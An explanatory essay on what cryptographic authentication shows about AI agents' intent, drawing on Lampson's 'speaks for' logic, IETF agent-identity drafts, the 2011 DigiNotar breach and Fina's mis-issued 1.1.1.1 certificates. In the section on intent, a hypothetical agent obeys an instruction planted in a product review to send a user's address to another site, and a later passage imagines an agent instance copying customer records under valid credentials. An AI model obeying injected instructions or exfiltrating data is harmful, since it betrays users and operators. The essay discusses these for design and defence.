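# What Authenticating an AI Agent Does and Does Not Say About Its Intent

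## What a signature and a certificate say about their holder

In computing, authentication means checking that a message or connection comes from the holder of a particular key or name. The web has done this for about three decades with digital certificates, small signed files that tie a cryptographic key to a website's name. The keys, the certificates, the organisations that issue them and the rules those organisations follow are together called public key infrastructure, or PKI. When a browser opens a bank's page over an encrypted connection, it uses PKI to check that it has reached the right site.

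Several groups now want something similar for AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that takes actions (browsing, buying, running code) with little step-by-step direction. Their proposals include signed web requests, certificates for agents, public registries, and tokens that record what a user has permitted. A shop that receives a request from an agent would like to know who is behind it and what they want. Credentials address the first question. How much they help with the second depends on what a credential establishes, which is easiest to see in an ordinary browser connection.

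### One connection, step by step

Suppose someone types the address of an invented shop, shop.example, into a browser. The shop's server has a pair of keys: a private key, which the shop keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to anyone. The server can use the private key to sign any message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the result as a channel that speaks for whoever knows the private key. A thief who copies the key can therefore sign just as well as the shop can.

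The browser opens the connection by sending a fresh random number. The server answers with its certificate and a signature over the exchange so far. Because the signature covers the fresh number, an eavesdropper who records it can't reuse it in a later connection. At this point the browser knows that the machine at the other end can use a certain private key, but not whose key it is.

The certificate fills that gap. It contains the name shop.example, the shop's public key and a pair of dates, and a certificate authority (CA, or issuer) has signed it. To check the CA's signature, the browser needs the CA's public key, which usually arrives in a second certificate signed by another CA, and so on up to a root certificate, which its owner signs itself. A self-signature proves nothing to a stranger, so the browser accepts the root only because the maker of the browser or the operating system put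 it on a list called the root store. The whole chain therefore depends on a software company's decision about which issuers to trust. The rules for issuers also depend on software makers. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, publishes the *Latest Baseline Requirements*, but these bind no CA until the software makers adopt and enforce them.

Next, the browser compares the name in the certificate with the address the person typed and checks the dates. Expiry limits how long a wrong or stolen credential stays useful. Since March 2026, a web certificate may last at most 200 days; the limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The CA may currently reuse a check of who controls the domain for up to 200 days, so a certificate near the end of its life can depend on a check that is almost 400 days old. Under the 2029 limits, that maximum age falls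 to 57 days.

A certificate can become unsafe to trust before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the private key. The CA can then revoke it, either by publishing a signed list of withdrawn certificates or by running a server that reports the status of one certificate at a time. Both methods depend on somebody noticing the problem and on the browser receiving the update. Lampson and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a highly secure source of information is hard to keep constantly available. An issuer that keeps its signing key offline is harder to compromise, but it can't revoke certificates quickly. They proposed pairing the offline issuer with an online countersigner whose statements expire quickly. An attacker who compromised only the countersigner could delay a revocation but do nothing worse.

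The major browsers also look for evidence that the CA entered the certificate in a transparency log, a record that anyone can search. If every check passes, the browser and server agree on an encryption key and the page loads.

### What the issuer checks

Everything so far assumes the CA had good reason to put shop.example next to that public key. How good that reason was depends on the type of certificate.

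For a domain-validated (DV) certificate, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. Typically the CA generates a long random value, and the applicant puts it somewhere only the domain's controller could, such as a file at a fixed path on the website or a record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. The CA looks for the value from several points on the network, so that diverting traffic near one of them isn't enough to fool it. None of this tells the CA who the applicant is. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, defines a DV certificate as one in which the CA makes no claims about the identity of the site's operator.

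An organisation-validated (OV) certificate also includes an organisation's name, and the CA has to verify that organisation's identity and address. It can check with a government agency where the organisation legally exists, consult a reliable third-party database, visit the premises, or accept a letter from someone like a lawyer or an accountant. The CA can also accept a utility bill as proof of address, but not of identity.

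Extended validation (EV) certificates identify their holder most fully. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026), the CA gives "reasonable assurance" that a specific legal entity controls the site, and identifies it by name, place of business, jurisdiction and registration number. The CA does not vouch that the company is actively doing business, obeys the law, is honest, or is safe to deal with. The guidelines state that EV certificates concern identity and "not … the behavior of the Subject". The CA/Browser Forum hopes the certificates will make phishing harder, partly because naming a company helps investigators find it. That may deter some abuse, but a registered company can still have bad intentions.

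### "Says" and "speaks for"

Lampson and colleagues formalized the reasoning behind authentication as a small logic. The logic is about principals, which can be people, machines, keys, companies or anything else that can be treated as the source of a statement. It has two central relations.

"$A$ says $s$" means that one may proceed as though $A$ had made the statement $s$. This is a technical use of the word. As Lampson and colleagues point out, $A$ may not be present and may never have seen $s$, which is a useful thing to remember when software sends messages in a person's name. "$A$ speaks for $B$", written $A \Rightarrow B$, means that whenever $A$ says something one may take $B$ to have said it too. With $\supset$ for "implies":

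$$(A \Rightarrow B) \supset \big((A \text{ says } s) \supset (B \text{ says } s)\big)$$

One more rule is necessary, about who can set up such relations. A principal can appoint others to speak for it: if $A$ says that $B$ speaks for $A$, then $B$ does. Anyone who already speaks for $A$ can make the appointment on $A$'s behalf, and Lampson and colleagues call this the handoff rule. It is how a CA gets into the picture. For the browser and the shop, the reasoning runs:

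1. $K_{ca} \Rightarrow$ shop.example. The browser assumes this, because the CA's root is in its root store.
2. $K_{ca}$ says ($K_{shop} \Rightarrow$ shop.example). This is the certificate.
3. So $K_{shop} \Rightarrow$ shop.example, by the handoff rule.
4. $K_{shop}$ says $s$. The browser has checked the signature.
5. So shop.example says $s$.

The browser applies the assumption in line 1 to practically every name on the web and every CA in its store, so any one of those CAs could, through malice or a mistake, certify somebody else's key as the shop's. Lampson and colleagues accept this risk for a system with a single authority. For large systems they prefer a tree of authorities, each trusted to certify only names close to its own, so that no root is trusted to certify keys for everyone. The web mostly does not limit CAs this way.

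Line 5 is where the logic stops. It contains no general rule that leads from "$A$ says $s$" to $s$. There is one exception, the appointment of spokesmen, and it exists because a principal is in a position to settle who may speak for it. For any other statement the receiver has to bring a premise of its own, namely that $A$ is reliable on the subject of $s$:

$$(A \text{ says } s) \supset s$$

No signature supplies that premise, and no certificate of the kinds described above does either.

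The evidence needed to trust a statement depends on the statement, even when the speaker is the same. Suppose a shop lists a kettle at £30 on its web page. The shop sets its own prices, so its word is about the best evidence a customer could have. If the shop also promises delivery by Thursday, the customer has to believe that it is competent as well as sincere, and a record of past orders would be more useful than the certificate. If the shop adds that the kettle will last twenty years, knowing for certain that the shop wrote this hardly helps.

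Now suppose the shop is authenticating the agent. An invented company called Fetcher runs a shopping agent, which requests the kettle page, signs the request with a key that a CA has certified for fetcher.example, and includes the sentence "I am only comparing prices". Using the same five lines, the shop can correctly conclude that fetcher.example says "I am only comparing prices". To conclude that the agent is only comparing prices, the shop must trust Fetcher about what the agent is doing and what it will do next. Announcing a purpose doesn't make it true in the way that a shop's announcement can set a price. Fetcher could be lying, or it could be sincere but wrong about its own software.

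If the sentence reads "my user only wants to compare prices", the recipient must also rely on the agent's account of what its user wants. The logic has a separate operator for quotation, and Lampson and colleagues warn that when $A$ quotes $B$, it does not follow that $B$ said it, since $A$ "could be mistaken or lying".

The shop can partly avoid the problem by making a decision that doesn't depend on the sentence. Lampson and colleagues separate authentication ("Who said this?") from authorisation ("Who is trusted to access this?"), and the shop could authorise fetcher.example to read only price pages. That limits the damage if the sentence is false. It works less well when the harmful purpose needs only the permitted access, as when someone who wants to build a counterfeit copy of the shop begins by reading its price pages.

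### Whose intent?

So far, "Fetcher" has stood for several parties. A model developer trained the model. Fetcher, the operator, wrote the agent's standing instructions, chose its tools, and is responsible for the service. A user, Ana, asked for a kettle. One agent instance, a running copy out of perhaps thousands, sent the request. Some of these parties can be the same. For example, if Ana runs an agent on her own laptop, she is both operator and user.

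*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws similar distinctions between the trained model, the configured agent, the running process (which engineers call a workload) and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A fingerprint of the model's weights doesn't identify the process making a request, and a certificate for that process doesn't show what the user allowed. Many organisations don't make these distinctions. In figures the paper cites, 45.6% run their agents on shared API keys (secret strings that a service accepts as a pass), and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. In the 1992 logic, a shared key "speaks for" everyone who knows it, so a request made with one shows only that it came from someone in that group.

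"Intent" also has several meanings. It can mean the user's instruction, the operator's purpose, or the goal the agent in fact pursues, and all three can differ for a single request. Suppose Ana wants a cheap kettle, while Fetcher wants to build a price database to sell to the shop's competitors. The agent has read a product review in which somebody planted an instruction to send Ana's address to another site, and it is now following that instruction, which is an attack called prompt injection. The signature on the request would verify in the same way if all three intents were harmless.

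Fetcher can state its own purpose, truthfully or not, and Ana knows what she asked for, but nobody is in quite that position with the third sense of intent. Lampson and colleagues could treat running a known program as much the same as behaving in a known way, because by "program" they meant something that obeys a specification. A language model with a page of instructions fits that definition badly. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They put verifying intent first among five gaps that, in their assessment, no current technology or regulation closes.

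### Which of them should an agent's identifier name?

A request can have many parties behind it, and the people who write the standards have not agreed on which of them an agent identifier refers to. Much of the argument takes place in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. One of its working groups maintains OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Another, WIMSE, works on identities for running software. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of September meetings in which the OAuth group discussed whether its long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

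One of those assumptions came up again at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, where the two groups held a joint session. An OAuth "client identifier" names a client, but according to Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (December 2026), people have not always been precise about whether "client" means a piece of software or one instance of it. The vagueness did little harm with older applications. Flanagan's example of where it starts to matter is an agent that creates a subagent to do part of a task, which raises the question of what the service dealing with the subagent needs to know.

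The drafts in circulation approach agent identity differently. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat the agent as one more workload. In an early version from February, the agent needs an identifier and credentials, which existing standards can provide. The WIMSE group has since adopted the proposal as a basis for its own work, but that does not make it a standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, an individual submission, objects that services see only the platform's client identifier, so every agent session "collapses into one identity". McGuinness proposes naming the instance in the access token and tying the token to a key that the instance holds. These approaches may turn out to be compatible. The IETF's minutes of a June OAuth group meeting record a question about whether agent identity could collapse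 into WIMSE identities "and be done", followed by the observation that the instance mechanism is somewhat different.

In the blog post *client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness describes an instance of a vendor's "planner-agent" that copies out a company's customer records. Its token is valid, the user did delegate authority to it, the permissions cover the records, and it has proved possession of the right key. A token that named the instance would help the company identify which running copy did it, and perhaps shut that one down without cutting off the rest. It would not have stopped the copying, because a properly named instance passes the same checks.

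Flanagan thinks the choice of identifier should depend on why one is wanted. She considers liability the most compelling reason. If an agent overspends its budget or buys something its user had ruled out, somebody has to work out who bears the cost, and it helps to know which parties took part and what authority each had. A service that wants to offer agents a more efficient interface needs much less information, and may not need to identify the agent at all. For access decisions, she finds that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little about whether it should be allowed to make that request". Conversely, a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it.

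Flanagan also worries about schemes that would transmit the user's intent along with the agent's identity. An airline learns a little when someone visits its website, but it would learn far more from the instruction the person gave an agent, which might be to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline doesn't need most of that to sell the ticket. Only Ana can say with authority what she asked her agent to do, and she may have good reasons not to tell the shop.

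## The takeover of the DigiNotar certificate authority in 2011

An identifier is only useful if it is accurate. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to issue a certificate for google.com. For most of August, people in Iran who tried to open Gmail reached someone else's server, and most browsers accepted it as Google's.

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for the Dutch government's online services. On 30 August 2011 it called in the security company Fox-IT, and the Dutch interior ministry soon took charge of the investigation. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), Fox-IT's final report to the ministry, reconstructed the takeover from about 400 disk images of 265 systems.

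### From a web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a room that staff entered with an electronic card, a PIN and a hand scan, but the intruder came in over the network. On 17 June 2011 the intruder (or intruders; the investigators left this open) compromised two public web servers that were running outdated software with known vulnerabilities. A configuration file on one of them contained the password to a database in the office network, and the firewall allowed the connection. By 1 July the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the CA servers. Prins (2011) added in the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that all of these servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single user name and a rather weak password gave access to all of them.

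To issue certificates, the intruder needed an active signing key as well as control of a CA server. The keys were in a separate hardware module, and an employee had to activate each one with a smartcard and a PIN. But several keys were active all the time because the CA software used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically, and this gave the intruder an opportunity to sign fraudulent certificates.

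The intruder's first attempts to issue rogue certificates, on 2 July, failed. On 10 July the intruder succeeded with a certificate for \*.google.com, a "wildcard" name that covers mail.google.com and every other address of that form. The intruder issued 283 rogue certificates by the end of that day and 124 more on each of 18 and 20 July, for a known total of 531. The names on them included www.cia.gov, login.yahoo.com and \*.torproject.org.

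DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, when staff repaired a broken automated test that compared issued certificates with the office records and found certificates that nobody had requested. DigiNotar revoked the ones it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the incident. It did not warn the browser makers or the public. The breach became public on 28 August, 40 days after the discovery, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a browser warning on a Google support forum and asked about it.

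DigiNotar had missed the certificate in that post. It could miss one because its logs were incomplete and were kept on machines the intruder controlled. Somebody had deleted database records, and the log of the server that handled government certificates had a gap of about eight hours. The log entries recorded the name on each certificate but not its serial number, which a CA needs to revoke it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found no matching certificate in the databases for 198 of the 531 entries. They found the serial number of the Google certificate used in the attack only in a deleted file that they recovered.

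The count of 531 rogue certificates is a minimum, because the investigators recognised them by their conspicuous names, and a rogue certificate for an ordinary Dutch company would not have stood out. They found 236 serial numbers that they could not match to any certificate. They also thought the CA software might have been able to produce copies of genuine older certificates that kept the original dates and differed only in the key. If so, even a certificate dated before the break-in could not be trusted.

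### Why the browsers' checks succeeded

To intercept a connection, the attacker first had to divert it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the likeliest method was to feed false entries to the servers that look up domain names, so that someone who typed Google's address correctly was sent to the wrong machine. After that, the connection went much as it did for shop.example:

- The server signed the browser's fresh random number correctly, because the attacker had the private key that matched the certificate.
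- DigiNotar's signature on the certificate was genuine, and the chain led to a root in the browser's root store.
- The name matched the address, and the dates ran from 10 July 2011 to 9 July 2013.
- When the browser asked DigiNotar's status server whether the certificate was still valid, the answer was "good".

DigiNotar's server checked serial numbers against a list of revoked certificates and returned "good" for any number not on it, including numbers that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. This followed the standard of the time. Between 30 July and 29 August, the server returned "good" for the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began treating any certificate missing from its office records as revoked.

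About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and a sample of the rest came mainly from proxies and similar relays, which Iranians may well have been using. The number of IP addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never checked the certificate's status. The attacker could have stolen the password, stored email, and login cookie of anyone whose connection they intercepted, and could then have used access to the email to reset passwords on other services.

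Chrome was the exception. Google wrote in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), as quoted in a reader's comment, that the then-current version of the browser allowed only "a very small subset of CAs" to vouch for Gmail. This technique is called pinning. DigiNotar wasn't in the subset, so Chrome rejected the certificate. Google could do this because it makes a browser as well as a mail service, but it couldn't stop DigiNotar's systems from signing the certificate or make other companies' browsers refuse it. Several people commenting from Iran pointed out that US sanctions kept them from downloading Chrome.

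### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Choosing a careful CA for its own certificates would not have helped Google either. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2013) note in *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* that a certificate for google.com from a German university is technically as valid as one from Google itself, provided both control a trusted signing certificate. They scanned the public internet 110 times in 2012 and 2013 and found 1,832 certificates that could sign others, held by 683 organisations, including libraries, museums and religious institutions. Only seven of those certificates restricted the names they could be used for.

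The effect of numbers like these is easy to calculate. Suppose that $n$ issuers can vouch for a name, and that each has the same probability $p$ of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. One issuer gets through the year safely with probability $1-p$, and all of them do with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability that at least one is compromised is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

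The values of $p$ below are invented for illustration, as are all the values of $n$ except the last, which is the 2013 count of organisations.

| Issuers that can vouch for the name | $p$ = 0.1% a year | $p$ = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 683 | 49.5% | 99.9% |

Real issuers are not equally secure. If each has its own probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one is compromised is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, which is at least as high as the probability for the least secure issuer. A website that moves to a better CA changes at most one term of that product. Issuers are not independent either. The investigators found a message on one of DigiNotar's servers with a phrase that had also appeared after a breach at Comodo, another CA, that March. If issuers tend to be compromised together, the chance that at least one is compromised is lower than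 the formula gives, but more of them are compromised in a bad year. So I would not read the table as a forecast. It does show why pinning works so well, since going from 683 issuers to five reduces the risk about a hundredfold when $p$ is 0.1%.

### Removing an issuer that others depend on

Browser makers began to withdraw their trust within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) described its decision as a complete removal, not a suspension, because DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many rogue certificates there were, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla had continued to trust Comodo after its breach that spring because Comodo had contained the problem and reported it at once. One commenter on the post objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, at the expense of DigiNotar's innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied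 that too little was known to block only the fraudulent certificates, and that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products.

Removing the root from the list was not enough, because other CAs had also signed some of DigiNotar's certificates and a browser could still build a valid chain through those CAs. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) describes the fix, which was to mark DigiNotar's certificates as explicitly distrusted.

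The Dutch government was in a harder position because it needed the certificates. At first it assured Mozilla that DigiNotar's certificates for government services were safe, and Mozilla exempted them. Days later, Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached the server that issued these certificates, and the government withdrew its assurance. On 3 September it took over DigiNotar's operations. Microsoft was about to block all DigiNotar certificates worldwide, but according to *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011), it delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week "at the explicit request of the Dutch government". During that week, Dutch users had to install the update manually to be protected.

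The government wanted the time mainly for connections between computers, because an automated link stops when its certificate is rejected, while a person who sees a certificate warning can telephone the office instead. The trade magazine CIO reported that the vehicle registry could not say when it would switch, because every organisation connected to it, including the police and insurers, had to change certificates at the same time. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* relays a newspaper report that the government was telling citizens to go back to pen and paper.

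Some of this trouble was avoidable. In *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the government's audit service, Dirkx (2012) found that officials had not known how many DigiNotar certificates each public body held or what they were for. Officials had also relied heavily on an accredited auditor that always announced its visits and whose last report on DigiNotar dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. Dirkx judged that the government reacted well once it knew, and that services escaped major damage partly by luck, because the worst news arrived on a Friday and left a weekend for the first repairs.

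A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Its parent company had predicted three weeks earlier that the breach would have minimal impact on that part of the business.

DigiNotar was a small issuer, but distrusting it still took a week of negotiation and months of replacement work. Durumeric and colleagues found one signing key whose compromise would have forced 26% of all HTTPS websites to get new certificates immediately. Browser makers would find it much harder to remove an issuer that large, even with strong evidence against it. Its customers would suffer immediate, visible harm, while the people endangered by continued trust may live in another country and not know they are at risk, as happened with the Iranian Gmail users.

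### A false name, and what it would mean for agents

In the 1992 logic, the browsers' inference was valid but depended on a bad assumption, that DigiNotar's key could speak for google.com, so they accepted a false name.

A criminal who holds a certificate for a domain he controls poses a different problem. The name on that certificate is true, so a browser can block the domain and the police can ask who registered it. When the name is false, the same measures affect the wrong party. Blocking google.com would have hurt Google, and Google's good reputation made the attacker's server look safer.

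The certificate also gave no evidence of what the attacker wanted. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded from how it was used, and against whom, that the aim was to spy on a large number of people in Iran. According to IEEE Spectrum, someone claiming to be the hacker said the motive was to punish the Dutch government for the conduct of its soldiers at Srebrenica in 1995. These explanations could both be true, but the way the certificate was used is better evidence than the claim.

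An identity system for agents would have the same weakness if it let every accepted issuer certify every name. Suppose a shop accepts agent certificates from 50 issuers. An intruder at any one of them could get a key certified for fetcher.example and place orders as Fetcher, and the shop would send its complaints, and perhaps its bills, to Fetcher. Restricting each issuer to certain names would reduce the risk. Letting Fetcher declare which issuers may certify its name would also help, provided the shop gets that declaration through a channel the intruder doesn't control.

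An operator that starts thousands of agent instances a day has to issue their credentials automatically, without waiting for an employee with a smartcard, so the signing key has to stay active, as DigiNotar's did. Short certificate lifetimes only partly offset this risk. Under the 47-day limit due in 2029, the rogue Google certificate would have expired around 26 August, three days before DigiNotar revoked it but after three weeks of mass interception. An intruder who still had access could also have issued another.

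The system would also be vulnerable if its status service treated unknown credentials as good, or if the only record of what an issuer had signed was on the issuer's own servers. Certificate Transparency, whose logs browsers now check, later addressed the second problem on the web. No such record existed in 2011, and the attack came to light because a person saw a warning in Chrome and asked about it in public. An agent that ran into the same failed check might log an error and try again, so its operator would have to make sure that such errors reach someone who will look into them.

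## Fina CA's mistaken certificates and the public logs that exposed them

Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed after the DigiNotar attack, puts a copy of each certificate in public logs that other organisations run. A certificate authority can still sign a certificate it shouldn't, but the owner of the name on it has a chance to see it and object.

In September 2025, outsiders searching the logs found certificates that Fina, a Croatian CA, had signed for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. The first of them was about eighteen months old. The logs had recorded the certificates as designed, but nobody outside Fina seems to have noticed them for most of that time.

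### How a certificate gets into a log

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original design. A browser needs evidence of logging when it opens a connection, and the most convenient place for that evidence is inside the certificate. But a CA can't log a certificate that it hasn't finished making. It gets round this with a precertificate, which has the same contents plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. For shop.example, the process runs as follows:

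1. The CA checks that the applicant controls shop.example, signs a precertificate and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log checks that the precertificate's chain leads to a root on the log's own list. This keeps out spam and ties every entry to an identifiable issuer.
3. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is the log operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period, which Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* gives as usually 24 hours.
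4. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the shop.
5. The shop's server sends the certificate to each visiting browser, which checks the logs' signatures on the timestamps.

Laurie and colleagues treat a CA's signature on a precertificate as showing its intent to issue the certificate. They consider that intent binding, so a wrong precertificate is as serious as a wrong certificate. A CA can commit itself in this way because it controls what it signs. In signing, it makes no such commitment about what the certificate's holder will do.

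In step 5 the browser checks the log operator's promise to log the certificate, but doesn't look for the entry in the log because that would slow the connection down. Somebody else therefore has to check that log operators keep their promises, and needs a way to do so without downloading a whole log for every certificate.

### A log with eight certificates

The logs make this possible with a Merkle tree, which relies on a hash function $H$. The function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

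Suppose a log holds eight entries, $d_0$ to $d_7$. The operator hashes each entry to get $h_0$ to $h_7$, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

$$h_{01}=H(h_0,h_1),\quad h_{23}=H(h_2,h_3),\quad h_{45}=H(h_4,h_5),\quad h_{67}=H(h_6,h_7)$$

$$h_{0123}=H(h_{01},h_{23}),\quad h_{4567}=H(h_{45},h_{67})$$

$$R_8=H(h_{0123},h_{4567})$$

The real logs also put one prefix before an entry and a different one before a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator signs the root $R_8$ together with the number of entries and the time. Changing one character of $d_2$ would change $h_2$, $h_{23}$, $h_{0123}$ and $R_8$.

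**Inclusion.** Someone who has the certificate $d_2$ can check whether it is in the log using three hashes that the log supplies: $h_3$, $h_{01}$ and $h_{4567}$. The checker computes $h_2$ from the certificate, combines it with $h_3$ to get $h_{23}$, combines that with $h_{01}$ to get $h_{0123}$, and combines that with $h_{4567}$. If the result equals $R_8$, the certificate is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes.

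Suppose the operator signed the root $R_6=H(h_{0123},h_{45})$ yesterday, when the log had six entries. To prove consistency, meaning that today's log only adds to yesterday's, the log supplies $h_{0123}$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$. The checker rebuilds $R_6$ from the first two hashes and $R_8$ from all three. If the operator had replaced $d_2$ overnight, no value of $h_{0123}$ would give both roots.

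A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. The operator would have signed both roots, so anyone who obtained two conflicting roots would have proof of misconduct. But people have to compare the roots they received to find the conflict. Google does some of this checking. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that tests logs for availability, inclusion and consistency, with engineers on rotation who aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

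Other programs, called monitors, download every new entry and search for particular names. Anyone can run one, and a website's owner can subscribe to a monitor that sends an alert whenever a CA logs a certificate for the site.

### What browsers require and what an entry proves

The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two different organisations must run those logs. Apple's Safari has a similar rule. If a copy of Chrome goes 70 days without an updated list of logs, it stops enforcing the requirement, because it might otherwise reject certificates that rely on newer logs.

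Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. Before then, a CA that skipped the logs broke no Chrome rule, but its certificates didn't work in Chrome.

In the notation of the 1992 logic, a log entry is lasting public evidence that $K_{ca}$ says ($K_{shop} \Rightarrow$ shop.example), but not that the key speaks for the shop. Laurie and colleagues write that a timestamp is "not a guarantee that the certificate is not misissued", because the owner of the name might not have looked at the logs, or the CA might have refused to revoke. Somebody has to notice the entry, decide whether it is legitimate and, if not, get the certificate revoked. The owner of the name usually decides, since it knows which certificates it ordered.

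### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public resolver, a service that looks up the network addresses of websites, at 1.1.1.1. Most certificates contain domain names, but a resolver's certificate may also need to contain its numerical address, because a device can't look up the resolver's name before it has a resolver. A device making an encrypted connection to 1.1.1.1 accepts any server with a trusted certificate for that address and the matching private key. An impostor with both could see which sites people look up and give them false addresses.

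According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina signed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Perincic's public incident report for Fina, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, adds a thirteenth, for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle. Perincic explained that staff had entered the addresses by mistake while testing the live issuing system.

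Since 2019, Fina's written rules had allowed staff to issue test certificates from the live system. The rules did not specify which names or addresses staff could use, or how soon they had to revoke the certificates. Fina's reviewers checked a sample of issued certificates, but the sample covered only customers' certificates. Fina also did not use a linter, a program that checks a certificate for errors before the CA issues it. Perincic attributed some of these gaps to staff turnover.

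The certificates support this explanation. They also contained names like test1.hr and ssltest5, most of them unregistered, and Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 35 minutes of issuing them. A spy would probably have been more careful. A certificate's type means little when the issuer skips the checks. These certificates were organisation-validated, yet one that Cloudflare reproduces names "TEST D.D.", a company that doesn't exist.

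Even if Fina issued the certificates by mistake, that doesn't establish what happened to their private keys. Fina told Cloudflare that the keys had never left its controlled environment and that staff had destroyed them, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 across the wider internet, but it could not have seen interception close to a user. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog about web certificates, also describes an accident as likely but calls intent irrelevant. That seems right for the decision to revoke, because a certificate that lets the wrong party impersonate a resolver is dangerous whatever the reason for issuing it.

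The certificates endangered only software that trusted Fina. Google, Apple and Mozilla had never included Fina in their default root stores, but Microsoft had, so the certificates were valid for programs that use the Windows list. This exposed Microsoft's users to the mistakes of an issuer that few of them would ever have needed. Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina and well over a hundred CAs in Microsoft's programme.

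### Eighteen months in public view

The logs contained the evidence partly by luck. Chrome and Safari require certificates to be logged, but they didn't trust Fina, so their requirement gave it no reason to log its certificates. Most resolver software doesn't require logging, so the certificates would have worked there without log timestamps, and Fina could have left them out of the logs. Perincic later disclosed 33 other valid certificates, of a type used under EU payment rules, that Fina had not logged.

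An intruder trying to impersonate 1.1.1.1 would have had good reason to keep the certificate out of the public logs. Certificate Transparency is therefore better at catching careless issuers than malicious ones when relying parties accept unlogged certificates.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. It gives three reasons why it didn't:

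- Its alert system did not work for certificates that contain numerical addresses.
- It had not built good enough filters, and CAs issue so many legitimate certificates for Cloudflare's names that staff could not review them all by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

Nobody raised the alarm for eighteen months, until somebody posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported them through Cloudflare's vulnerability programme, but staff misjudged both reports. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message sent to a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September, listed three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare's team picked it up at 10:59 UTC. Microsoft had blocked the certificates by that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by 06:35 the next morning, less than 20 hours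 after Cloudflare's team picked up the message.

Other readers of the list soon found more faulty certificates in Fina's public record, including some for private network addresses, which no CA can validate, and some for names with spaces in them. They found these by searching data that had been publicly available all along.

### Whether shorter lifetimes would have helped

The longest-lived of the twelve certificates was valid from 24 May 2025 until Fina revoked it on 4 September, about 102 days later. Without the revocation, it would have lasted a full year. The new limits on certificate lifetimes would have affected it as follows.

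| Maximum lifetime | Latest expiry date | Reduction in the 102 days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days (since March 2026) | 10 December 2025 | None |
| 100 days (from March 2027) | 1 September 2025 | 2 days |
| 47 days (from March 2029) | 10 July 2025 | 55 days |

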